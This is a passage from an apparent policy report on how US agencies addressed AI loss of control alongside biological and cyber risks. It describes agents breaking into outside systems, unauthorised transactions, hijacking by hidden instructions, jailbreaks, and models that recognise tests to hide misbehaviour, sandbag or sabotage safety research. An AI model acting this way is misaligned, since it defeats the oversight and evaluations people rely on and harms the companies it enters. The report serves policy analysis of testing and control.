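Cybersecurity officials could reasonably reply that none of this requires putting a new agency in charge. An AI system can escape only through computers, and it needs passwords, network connections and computing power, as a human hacker does. Companies can limit its access and watch its activity with methods security teams already use. CISA advises organisations to fit the risks of AI agents into their existing cybersecurity frameworks.

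The reply works well for the victim of a break-in. Hugging Face detected the July 2026 intrusion and began to contain it before learning that OpenAI's models were responsible, so it didn't matter at that stage whether the intruder was human. The FBI can also help with the cleanup. In 2021 it got a court's permission to delete, without first asking the owners, malicious code that hackers had left on hundreds of private servers. That would be a useful precedent for removing a copied model, although the 2021 warrant concerned a crime by human hackers.

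It works less well when the AI system does nothing that looks like hacking. A company might give an agent access to its bank account to pay suppliers, and the agent might use its own password to make payments that nobody asked for.

In October 2026 NIST, the NSA and CISA distinguished AI control incidents from ordinary cyber incidents in ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test highly capable agents. The practices use "super intelligence", or SI, the administration's new term for AI. They define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026). The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system is the target of an ordinary cyber incident. One event can be both, as when an escaped agent breaks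 into another company. The agencies' examples also include unauthorised financial transactions and unauthorised control of physical equipment.

The definition leaves out actions that an outsider tricked the agent into taking, for instance by hiding instructions in a web page. The usual cyber agencies can look for the adversary in those cases, but the new category covers cases in which there may not be one.

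Incident reporting is divided in the same way. Companies should meet any legal duty to report cyber incidents to CISA, but may choose whether to share details of control incidents with centres at NIST and the NSA, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is also considering splitting its main incident-response guidance, with one part for cybersecurity incidents and possibly another for misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions.

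Ordinary security methods may also fall short against an AI agent acting on its own. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* describes a NIST workshop in May 2026 at which participants warned that isolating one machine might not stop an agent with access to many connected services. After an ordinary break-in, a security team can fix the vulnerability and restore the system from a backup, but if the model itself is misaligned, the backup will be too. AI researchers have to work out why the model behaved as it did and perhaps retrain it.

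The cyber agencies can deal with much of what happens after an AI breaks into a computer system. But they have no authority over the earlier decisions that matter most, such as whether a company should run a risky test or which safeguards it may switch off.

### The State Department's report

One security agency did take up loss of control early. In late 2022 the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which tries to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction, commissioned a study from Gladstone AI, a small company that briefed officials on AI. The contract, worth about $250,000, covered the risks from both weaponised and misaligned AI, which the government did not usually ask about together.

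Gladstone AI interviewed more than 200 people, including officials and employees of leading AI companies, for its March 2024 report, *Defense in Depth*. The report treated weaponisation and loss of control as the two main dangers from advanced AI. It called for emergency safeguards, more safety research and plans for AI incidents. It also called on Congress to create an agency that would license the most powerful models, and to make it illegal to train models with more than a certain amount of computing power without permission.

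Those last proposals drew most of the attention. Critics thought Congress was very unlikely to accept such strict limits, and Congress did not enact them. The State Department confirmed that it had commissioned the report but stressed that the report did not represent the government's views.

A nonproliferation bureau could commission the study because it could treat advanced AI as another dangerous technology that might spread. But the bureau's work was diplomacy. It had no power over American AI companies and no programme that could carry out the plan, so another department or Congress would have had to act on it. In 2025 the State Department merged the bureau with its arms control bureau.

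## What were agencies told to do about each risk?

President Biden gave federal agencies their first detailed instructions on dangerous AI in *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which he signed on 30 October 2023, while Gladstone AI was still working on its study. A year later he signed the 2024 memorandum on AI and national security. President Trump's White House set out its own programme in the AI Action Plan in July 2025. All three documents assign work on biological weapons and contain something on keeping AI systems under control, but they differ a good deal in who had to do the work and by when.

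### Three dangers in the 2023 order

The order's section on safety and security dealt largely with dual-use foundation models. The definition required a model to have at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. It also included models that were not yet dangerous if someone could easily modify them to be dangerous.

The definition gave three examples of serious risks: a model might make it much easier for non-experts to make or obtain CBRN weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, or permit "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". Having safeguards did not exempt a model from the definition.

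The definition gave the three dangers equal weight, but the instructions that followed did not. The table lists the main instructions, with the order's deadlines converted into dates.

| Danger | Who had to act | Deadline | What they had to produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Secretary of Homeland Security | 27 April 2024 | A report to the President on how people could misuse AI to make these weapons |
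| CBRN weapons | Secretary of Defense | 27 February 2024 | A contract for a National Academies study of AI and biosecurity |
| CBRN weapons | Director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) | 27 April 2024 | A framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA |
| CBRN weapons | Secretary of Commerce, through NIST | 27 April 2024 | The start of work with industry on technical standards for screening |
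| CBRN weapons | Agencies that fund life-science research | 180 days after the framework | A rule that grant holders buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow it |
| CBRN weapons | Secretary of Homeland Security | 180 days after the framework | A method for stress-testing the screening, then yearly reports |
| CBRN weapons and threats to infrastructure | Secretary of Energy | 26 July 2024 | A plan for tools that test whether AI models can produce dangerous information |
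| Cyberattack | Agencies that oversee critical infrastructure | 28 January 2024, then yearly | Assessments of how AI could make infrastructure more vulnerable |
| Cyberattack | Secretary of Commerce | 28 January 2024 | Proposed rules making cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models |
| Cyberattack | Secretaries of Defense and Homeland Security | 27 April 2024 | Trials of AI that finds and fixes flaws in government software |
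| Evasion of human control | Secretary of Commerce | 28 January 2024 | A requirement that companies report certain test results, including any on self-replication |

Section 4.4 of the order is entirely about CBRN weapons, "with a particular focus on biological weapons". Four of its six instructions concern synthetic DNA, which most people would need to order from a company if they wanted to turn a computer design into a pathogen.

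Other parts of the order also dealt with biological and chemical weapons. NIST had to start work on benchmarks for dangerous AI capabilities, and the order gave cybersecurity and biosecurity as examples. Agencies had to check whether the data they published could help someone train an AI system to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Evasion of human control had no section of its own. The only instruction that came close to addressing it required companies to submit reports, which also covered biological and cyber tests.

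The order still offered some support to any officials who wanted to study misaligned AI. It defined red-teaming, or attacking a system to find its faults, broadly enough to include searching for "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors", and it required NIST to write guidelines for this kind of testing. But it didn't require any official to produce anything specifically about AI systems escaping control, so officials could ignore the subject without missing a deadline.

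### What companies had to report

The order told the Commerce Department to collect red-team results from developers of dual-use foundation models. NIST was supposed to write guidance on the tests first. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run in four areas:

- whether the model made it easier to develop, acquire or use biological weapons
- whether it could find and exploit software flaws
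- whether it could use software or tools to influence real or virtual events
- whether it could replicate itself or spread

The last of these would have covered a test of whether a model could copy itself to another company's server. But the list applied only to tests a company had already run, so a developer that had never tested for self-replication had nothing to report about it.

The list also left out deception, even though the order's definition named it as a way for a model to evade control. A model could behave well whenever it detected a test and badly the rest of the time without copying itself. If a company discovered this, none of the four headings clearly required the company to report it. NIST's guidance could have addressed this, but the AI Safety Institute's first draft, in July 2024, focused on misuse.

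The Commerce Department also had to decide which models the requirement covered. The definition depended on what a model could do, which is hard to know before training. In the meantime, the order used the number of operations, or single steps of arithmetic, that went into training. It covered general models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower.

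The order required owners to report any computing cluster that could theoretically perform at least 10²⁰ operations a second. At that speed, training would reach the general threshold of 10²⁶ operations in 10⁶ seconds, or about eleven and a half days, and the biological threshold of 10²³ operations in 1,000 seconds, or less than 17 minutes. Real training takes longer because no cluster runs at its theoretical maximum for long.

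The order did not explain the lower threshold, but there is a good reason for one. A specialised model can become very capable in biology without the computation needed to learn languages, programming and everything else a chatbot can do. AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of proteins with considerable accuracy from the structures of about 200,000 proteins, according to *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), the National Academies study that the order commissioned.

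There was no separate threshold for models that might evade control. Setting one would have been hard because nobody had identified a type of training data that produces this ability. The general threshold was the obvious substitute, but it was high. Outside researchers estimated that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, had used about a fifth of the computing power needed to reach it.

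### What the agencies delivered

Homeland Security Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas assigned the CBRN report to the CWMD Office. Callahan, the office's head, said in a podcast interview on Audioboom that Mayorkas came to the office "because we are the subject matter experts". Her staff spoke to every major developer of large language models, and to allied governments, trade associations, think tanks and academics. They then discussed their findings repeatedly with other departments.

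The office finished the 24-page report in late April 2024, around the deadline, and DHS published it on 21 June, according to MeriTalk. DHS had already released excerpts on 29 April. *Emerging AI technologies make it easier for bad actors* (Barr, 2024) reported the excerpts' main warning, that AI would make it easier to "conceptualize and conduct" CBRN attacks.

The full report was more balanced than this warning. Defense One's *DHS details how AI could amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024) noted that AI could also help defenders and that attackers would still struggle to access a laboratory. The report raised the concern that attackers might get around this by using cloud laboratories, automated facilities that run experiments for remote customers. Axios' *DHS: AI holds promises, risks for biosecurity* (2024) likewise reported that AI could both strengthen and weaken biosecurity.

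The report found that AI companies differed in how they approached safety and in how easily they could consult experts on chemical and biological threats. According to FedScoop, the report recommended stricter checks on who can use high-risk scientific databases, and standards for deciding which language model answers are "unacceptably dangerous".

These recommendations were not binding, and they built on companies' voluntary safety commitments. Still, within six months of the order, the President had a written assessment of how AI could help people make these weapons and what the government might do about it. He had not asked any department for a similar assessment of AI systems that evade control.

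The Defense Department gave its contract to the National Academies, private bodies that advise the government on science. The order had called for a study of how AI could increase or reduce biological risks, and whether the government's pathogen data was safe to use for training AI models. The study came out in 2025, after Trump had revoked the order. It probably survived because the department had already signed the contract.

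*The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* found that biological AI models of the time had only a limited ability to predict how a pathogen causes disease, which made it much harder to design a dangerous new pathogen from scratch. Even a fairly reassuring finding like this helps officials decide which dangers to work on first.

OSTP issued its framework for screening DNA orders in April 2024. It built on the voluntary guidance that HHS had given DNA companies since 2010. The executive order's main addition was that agencies funding life-science research had to require their grant holders to buy from suppliers that followed the framework. This let the government influence DNA companies without a new law, but customers with no federal money could still buy from suppliers that did not screen.

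The Commerce Department also began on time. On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, its Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it believed were developing dual-use foundation models or planning to. In September it proposed a permanent rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), that would have required companies to report every quarter on what they had done and what they planned for the next six months. A company that no longer met the criteria would have had to keep filing until it had reported no changes seven times in a row.

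The bureau justified the rule by citing the defence industry's needs, because its power to demand the information came from the Defense Production Act. It wanted to know whether US companies were building models that military suppliers could use, and whether those models were reliable and secure against attack. It warned that products containing them might behave unpredictably and cause dangerous accidents.

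That warning comes close to a concern about misaligned AI. But the Bureau of Industry and Security listed self-replication tests under a different heading, the danger that foreign adversaries or non-state actors would use the models to threaten national defence. In its announcement, the bureau again mentioned limiting the risk of misuse by those groups. It would have collected the same information for either reason, but officials who read the reports with adversaries in mind might have paid less attention to a model that copied itself unprompted.

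The reporting rule never took effect. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still listed it as a proposal in November 2024 in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Two months later, Trump revoked the order that the rule was meant to carry out.

### What the 2024 memorandum added

The 2023 order required White House officials to draft a memorandum on AI and national security, which did more about loss of control than the order had. In *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, Biden (2024) made the AI Safety Institute (AISI) the government's main point of contact with AI developers. He also told the Commerce Department to build a lasting capability to test models before release, and listed "system autonomy" among the risks to cover, alongside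 cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

The memorandum gave AISI 180 days to seek pre-release tests of at least two frontier models. The tests had to assess whether a model could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior" and whether it could automate the development and deployment of other models with dangerous capabilities. The second ability matters for loss of control because AI systems that build their successors could improve faster than people can check them.

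The best evidence that the government did not ignore the subject is that Biden gave a named institute a specific job with a deadline, which the 2023 order had not done. The institute also had to report its findings to the President at least once a year.

The wording leaves some doubt about what AISI had to look for. If a criminal asks a model to carry out a cyberattack and it does so by itself, the model is acting autonomously and maliciously, but the criminal is still in control of it. Testing for that ability would be useful, since a model that can act for long periods without help would also be harder to stop if it were misaligned. But the test would not show whether the model would carry out an attack unprompted.

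Biden also followed up less on the work on autonomy than on the work on weapons. The table shows the main tasks and their deadlines.

| Risk | Who had to act | Task | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous behaviour and automated AI development | AISI | Seek voluntary tests of at least two models | 22 April 2025 |
| Chemical and biological weapons | AISI | Cover these weapons in the same tests | 22 April 2025 |
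| Chemical and biological weapons | AISI | Publish guidance on how to measure the relevant abilities | 22 April 2025 |
| Chemical and biological weapons | National Science Foundation | Seek to bring researchers and publishers together to agree how to publish risky biological models and data | 22 April 2025 |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Energy Department, DHS and AISI | Write a roadmap for classified tests of AI models | 22 May 2025 |
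| Chemical and biological weapons | Energy Department | Set up a pilot project with facilities for classified tests | 21 July 2025 |
| Chemical and biological weapons | OSTP, National Security Council staff and the White House pandemic office | Write guidance on biological and chemical research done by computer | 17 April 2026 |
| Cyberattack | National Security Agency | Develop rapid classified tests | 21 February 2025 |
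| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Energy Department, mainly through its nuclear security agency | Seek to develop rapid classified and unclassified tests | 21 February 2025 |

AISI's guidance for developers had to explain how to measure abilities relevant to biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and to cover the misuse of models to harass or impersonate people. The list of topics did not include measuring autonomy, although AISI could have addressed it under the general heading of risk management.

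The classified roadmap had to say how many tests the government should run, which should come first and how to protect secret information. Testers may need such information about weapons to judge whether a model's answer would work, and their questions could reveal which steps matter most. The roadmap also had to ensure that nobody could mistake the tests for an attempt to develop weapons. DHS would advise on whether a proposed test was feasible and help interpret the results, while the Energy Department would provide laboratories and staff.

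Biden did not order a similar roadmap for autonomy. Autonomy testing needed less secrecy, because testing whether a model can copy itself does not require knowing how to build a weapon. But the roadmap he did order also planned for continuing the work, and it involved departments that already had laboratories, experts and staff with security clearances. Autonomy testing depended on AISI, which was less than a year old and needed the companies' consent.

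The memorandum also told eight agencies to prioritise research on AI safety, including ways to understand what happens inside a model. Its definition of AI safety covered accidents and unintended behaviour as well as malicious use, so research on misaligned AI would have qualified. But the memorandum did not put any of the eight in charge or set a deadline.

A separate part of the memorandum dealt with the government's own use of AI. It listed nine risks for national security agencies to watch for, including invasions of privacy, discrimination and poor performance. Losing control of a system was not one of them, though some cases might have come under threats to physical safety. A classified annex covered adversaries' use of AI, among other subjects, so the public text does not show everything Biden ordered.

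The memorandum's timing was at least as big a problem as its wording. Biden signed it on 24 October 2024, less than two weeks before Trump won the election, and every testing deadline in it fell after Biden left office.

### What survived the change of president

Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. This ended the company reporting requirement, which was meant to continue indefinitely and was the order's only instruction related to the evasion of human control. The revocation did not undo finished reports, so the government kept the main products of its work on biology, including the assessment that the CWMD Office had delivered nine months earlier.

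Trump did not name the 2024 memorandum in the January revocation, but he told his national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend which to cancel. So agencies had little reason to hurry with tasks that might soon be canceled. Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether agencies completed the biological roadmap, because it was meant for the national security adviser and concerned classified tests.

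Of the earlier policies, DNA screening most clearly survived the change of administration. In May 2025 Trump signed an executive order on biological research that gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the 2024 screening framework. Two months later the White House published its plan for AI. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a copy of the text, shows that the new administration wanted stricter screening than its predecessor. Institutions with federal research money would have to use suppliers that checked both the DNA sequence and the customer. The government would enforce this instead of relying on suppliers to declare that they complied. OSTP would also help suppliers share information about suspicious customers.

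OSTP missed its 90-day deadline by more than a year. The White House released the new policy on 5 November 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must now buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. NIST must develop the standards and tests. The duties fall on DNA suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on the companies that build AI models.

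Another policy, from July 2026, addresses some of the issues on which Biden had wanted guidance. The Congressional Research Service explains that it applies to researchers who plan to make or modify certain dangerous organisms from computer designs. It does not prohibit purely computational work, including developing AI models that design organisms, unless an entity of concern, such as a country of concern, is involved.

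These delays show that an established agency with a clear task can still be slow. But two presidents who disagreed about AI regulation gave the same White House office the same job, and the office eventually produced a policy. The requirement to report self-replication tests was not renewed in this way. The Action Plan described Biden's order as the beginning of an "onerous regulatory regime" and did not propose a replacement for the company reports.

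The plan still called for the government to test frontier models. It gave the lead to AISI's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), working with the developers and with agencies that knew about weapons and cyberattacks. It named cyberattacks, "novel security vulnerabilities" and CBRN weapons as risks, and added explosives to the list.

The plan did not repeat the memorandum's instructions to test for autonomous malicious behaviour and automated AI development, though CAISI could still have included both under the broad heading of national security risks. The plan told CAISI to look for hidden backdoors "and other malicious behavior", but only in AI systems from adversary countries. It did not explicitly cover American models that misbehaved without foreign involvement.

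However, the plan went further on research than either of Biden's documents. It called for a research programme on interpretability (understanding how a model reaches its answers), control of AI systems, and robustness against attempts to manipulate them. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds ambitious technology for the military, would lead the programme with help from CAISI and the National Science Foundation. The plan also called for making these subjects a priority in the next national strategy for AI research.

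This gave research on control a lead agency for the first time in the three documents. The reason given in the plan was mainly military. People who build AI models often cannot explain why a model produced a particular answer, so its behaviour is hard to predict and it is risky to use in defence, where lives are at stake. Better methods of control would help with that problem and could also make a loss of control less likely, whatever the purpose of the research.

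DARPA's role was still narrow. It could pay scientists to develop ways to detect or restrain a misaligned model, but the plan did not ask it to test companies' models, make companies use the resulting methods or respond if a system escaped. The plan's separate proposals for responding to AI incidents went mostly to NIST and CISA.

The plan's other proposal on control was a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for problems, including weaknesses in "use control". The Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments would organise it with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. A hackathon can find faults and attract talented people to the subject, but it gives none of the five organisers an ongoing responsibility.

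The plan called its proposals "recommended policy actions" and set no deadlines for the research on control. White House officials expected to carry out its more than 100 directives within six to twelve months, according to *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump. Halfway through that period, the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee (2026) called OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, to a hearing on the plan. In its briefing paper, the committee asked how his office was coordinating the agencies and what might hinder them in carrying out the recommendations.

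## What did the government test AI models for?

Biden's 2024 memorandum and Trump's Action Plan both relied on a small institute in the Commerce Department to test AI models. The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) on 1 November 2023, two days after the executive order, and placed it inside NIST, which does not regulate companies. No law established the institute or gave it powers of its own.

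AISI therefore had to ask for access. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements to let it study major new models before and after their release. The agreements were voluntary, so a company could withhold a model or allow only a short test. AISI could not delay a release or order a change, whatever it found.

### How the mission changed in 2025

When the Commerce Department announced AISI, it promised standards for safety, security and testing, and places where researchers could evaluate "emerging AI risks". These aims were broad enough to include loss of control.

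In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned AISI into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Under the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, CAISI would keep the voluntary agreements and continue testing AI capabilities that might threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

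Loss of control is not on that list. The words "such as" allow other risks, so CAISI could have tested for it, but only if officials accepted that the risk was demonstrable. In mid-2025 a sceptic could easily have argued that it was not, because most of the evidence came from artificial settings. CAISI was to look for hidden malicious behaviour only in AI systems from adversary countries, under both the statement and the Action Plan that followed a month later.

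The argument was weaker by late 2026, after agents from several American companies had broken into outside systems during tests. By then the administration had renamed the center again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). But in November 2026 its official NIST web page still had the sentence about demonstrable risks, with the same three examples.

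NIST's outside partners were organised around similar topics. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that in 2026 NIST reorganised its consortium of about 280 companies, universities and other organisations into six task groups. One covers chemical and biological security, but none is specifically about loss of control. The groups on testing and on risks could still cover it.

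### The joint tests of late 2024

AISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024. They published the results in November, in their first joint pre-deployment evaluation. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes tests in four areas: biology, cyber capabilities, software and AI development, and the model's safeguards against harmful requests.

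For biology, AISI used LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical research. AISI chose five of its eight categories, 1,166 questions in all, covering DNA and protein sequences, copying genes into other organisms (cloning), laboratory procedures, and the figures and tables in research papers (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The model did much worse than human experts on cloning, laboratory procedures and figures, about as well on tables, and slightly better on sequences when it could use biology software. UK AISI ran its own biology tests but did not publish the results.

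In the cyber tests, the model had to break into practice systems and find a hidden string of text. It had up to ten attempts at each task and needed to succeed only once. AISI gave it 40 public challenges, and it solved 32.5% of them, against 35% for the best of the older models used for comparison. UK AISI used 47 challenges, including 32 that it had developed privately so that the answers were less likely to be in the model's training data. The model solved 36% of the 14 challenges rated suitable for someone with one to three years' experience in cybersecurity, against 29% for the best older model. Each gap was a single task, so the tests could not show whether the new model was better or worse at hacking.

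The part on AI development came closest to testing for loss of control. AISI asked the model to work as an agent and improve the speed or quality of other AI models. On a scale where 100% meant matching the best human improvement, it scored 57% on average, compared with 48% for the best older model. A dangerous system might need the ability to build better AI systems without much help. But the task was ordinary engineering work that the testers had assigned, and the score didn't measure whether the model would act against their wishes.

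The safeguard tests were about malicious users. Both institutes tried jailbreaks, inputs designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse, and could routinely get around the safeguards they tested.

In December the institutes published a second joint evaluation, of OpenAI's o1 (US AISI and UK AISI 2024). It covered biology, cyber and AI development again, but not safeguards. The institutes noted that their results were limited partly because the version they tested lacked some of the protections planned for the public release. The model solved 45% of AISI's 40 cyber challenges, against 35% for the best comparison model. Specialists from CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) then read the records of its attempts and judged how realistic the tasks were. AISI could borrow these specialists because other agencies already employed them to work on cyberattacks.

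Both reports warn against treating the results as a sign that a model is safe or suitable for release. The institutes had limited time with each model and expected ordinary users to discover techniques the testers had missed.

AISI also ran a small exercise with UK AISI and Singapore's institute in October and November 2024. According to NIST, they tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on school mathematics, reading comprehension and questions in fourteen languages. They knew that leading models already did very well on some of these tests, and mainly wanted to learn how three governments could run the same test together.

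### Nuclear secrets and the testing taskforce

The National Nuclear Security Administration started testing earlier, for a risk that only the government could assess properly. Anthropic announced in November 2024 that the agency had been testing Claude since April to find out whether it might reveal information useful for making a nuclear weapon. The agency ran the tests in a classified environment, and the results are secret.

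In August 2025 Anthropic described an automatic filter that had come out of this work. It separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, such as a student's questions about reactors. Anthropic built it using the nuclear agency's list of signs that a conversation might be dangerous. In early tests on artificial conversations, the filter was right about 96% of the time. The agency, which already guarded nuclear secrets, had found a possible weakness and helped a company reduce it without any new legal power.

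To draw on such expertise more widely, AISI set up and chaired the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce in November 2024. Its first members came from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and from the National Institutes of Health. They planned to work on subjects including nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

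Most of these subjects matched work the taskforce's members already did. The Energy Department could send nuclear scientists and the NSA could send hackers, but no department had a team that studied AI systems escaping control. The taskforce could have added this subject, but AISI would have had to find most of the specialists itself.

The taskforce continued after the change of president. In May 2026 NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said that experts from across the government regularly gave feedback through the taskforce. Developers often supplied models with safeguards reduced or removed, which let testers see what the models could do when they did not refuse. The agreements allowed tests in classified environments.

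### CAISI's published evaluations

CAISI's best-known public evaluations are of Chinese models. In September 2025 it compared several DeepSeek models with American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the DeepSeek models performed worse, cost more and were less secure, and that their censorship might also pose a risk.

One security test measured agent hijacking, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on the American models. This is a serious weakness, but the danger comes from the person who wrote the instructions. CAISI did similar work on American products. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* describes how CAISI specialists helped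 both companies find security problems, to help protect them from malicious hackers and other threats.

CAISI then evaluated newer Chinese models. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and combined the results of several benchmarks into one score. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* puts the model about eight months behind the leading systems.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) followed in July. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it. CAISI judged it about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, and about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February 2026. NIST (2026) adds in a summary that GLM-5.2 may resist hijacking and jailbreaks better than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested, but that people who run such a model themselves can still get around its safeguards.

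The table shows the main subjects of each test, according to public accounts. It leaves out V4 Pro, for which CAISI's main result was a combined score. "Autonomy" here means the ability to carry out long or important work without human help.

| Test | Biology | Cyber | Autonomy | Deception or sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with UK AISI, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Partly, through AI development | No |
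| OpenAI o1, with UK AISI, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Partly, through AI development | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B, with UK AISI and Singapore, 2024 | No | No | No | No |
| Claude, by the nuclear agency, from 2024 | No, nuclear only | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek models, 2025 | No | Yes | No | No |
| GLM-5.2, 2026 | No | Yes | No | No |
| Total out of six | 2 | 4 | 2, in part | 0 |

The government tested more for cyber risks than for biological ones, so it was not simply testing for the dangers that the oldest agencies handled. But both risks come from what a person might use a model to do. None of the six tests was designed to find out whether a model would deceive or sabotage the people it worked for.

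These six are a small and perhaps unrepresentative sample. CAISI said in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, but it has published few of them. It may have tested for deception in private. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress had been asking why since August.

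The government kept its focus on hacking after the summer's break-ins. In August 2026 the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). Such tests can show how much damage an escaped agent could do, but companies also need to know why an agent would attack someone without being asked.

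### Why biology was easier to test

A biologist can start testing an AI model with questions whose answers she knows, such as what the mistake is in a laboratory procedure. If the questions are multiple-choice, a computer can mark thousands of answers quickly. The government did not have to write its own questions at first, because LAB-Bench already provided them.

The government could also check models' answers that nobody outside it could. Scientists at the weapons laboratories know from classified work which steps in making a weapon are difficult and which published methods fail, so they can tell whether a model's advice would help an attacker. An outside expert might only be able to say it sounds plausible.

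AISI could also compare a model's score with those of experts with doctorates who had taken the LAB-Bench test. The experts could skip questions, but AISI made the models answer every one, so it gave the experts the credit they would have earned on average by guessing on the questions they skipped.

Despite these advantages, the tests were not conclusive. AISI noted that it had tested ordinary research skills, not knowledge of biological weapons, and that a model can sometimes pick the right answer from a list by ruling out the others. A better test would measure uplift, the extra help a person gets from the model. It would give some people an AI model and others none, ask both groups to do real laboratory work, and compare the results.

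CAISSI and the company Scale AI used the same basic approach for chemistry in DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm. Experts curated the questions, and evaluators with doctorates reviewed them. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested about 30 leading models. On average they answered about half the questions correctly, and the best model answered about 67% correctly. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous. Scale kept the questions private so that developers could not train their models on them.

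### What a loss-of-control test must measure

To test for loss of control, testers need to know whether a model could do something dangerous without help, such as copy itself or hide what it is doing. They also need to know whether it would do so unasked, and whether the company's safeguards would catch and stop it. AISI's tasks in cyber and AI development measured part of a model's ability to do such things.

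Ability is the easiest of these to test, because one success proves it. Tendency is harder because the behaviour may be rare. Suppose a model sabotages its work once in every 1,000 jobs. If testers give it 100 jobs, they have about a 90% chance of seeing no sabotage (0.999^100 ≈ 0.905). A company that used the same model for a million jobs would expect about 1,000 cases.

Testers also have no simple answer key. An agent that deletes a file might be following a vague instruction, making a mistake or destroying evidence, so testers have to read what it did before and after. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate agents, told the Associated Press that earlier methods checked only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. That check can miss a huge mistake along the way. He said there was still no standard process for testing how safely agents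 act in the real world.

Comparing models with people is also less useful for judging the risk of losing control. If a model does as well as a trained biologist, officials learn something about how much it might help an amateur. But a model is not safe just because it deceives its supervisor only about as often as a human employee would, since thousands of copies may be running at once and making the same decision.

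The greatest difficulty is that a capable model may recognise a test, because test situations often look artificial. If it behaves well only because it has recognised the test, the testers learn little about how it will behave in real use.

A misaligned model that recognises nine tests out of ten, behaves perfectly in those, and misbehaves in half of the rest would pass 95% of its tests, while a model with no bad intentions would pass all of them. A tester who runs only a few tests probably could not tell the two apart.

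The same problem can affect biology tests, since a model could deliberately give wrong answers to seem less capable. But testers have more ways to check for this. They can give the model hints or compare it with earlier versions, where a sudden drop in its score on a subject would look suspicious. Good behaviour raises less suspicion because it is what everyone hopes to see.

CAISI did publish research on one related problem, agents that cheat in evaluations, for instance by finding the answer online or exploiting a fault in the scoring. It was mainly concerned that cheating makes scores unreliable. But an agent that cheats is also pursuing a high score instead of doing the task as its developers intended, which is a small example of misalignment.

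A government test was still possible. UK AISI built one in which a model works as a research assistant inside a simulated AI company and has opportunities to sabotage safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes its use on four models. UK AISI also measured how well each model could tell a test from real use, and how readily it did so, because the main result is hard to interpret without this. The test is a simulation and cannot prove that a model is safe, but it directly examines what a model tends to do, which none of the published American tests did.

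### NIST's guidance on misuse

AISI also wrote guidance for companies that test their own models. It published a first draft on managing the misuse of dual-use foundation models in July 2024 and a second in January 2025. The first draft set out seven objectives. A company should:

- think ahead about how people might misuse its model
- plan how to manage that risk
- protect the model from theft
- measure how much it could help with misuse
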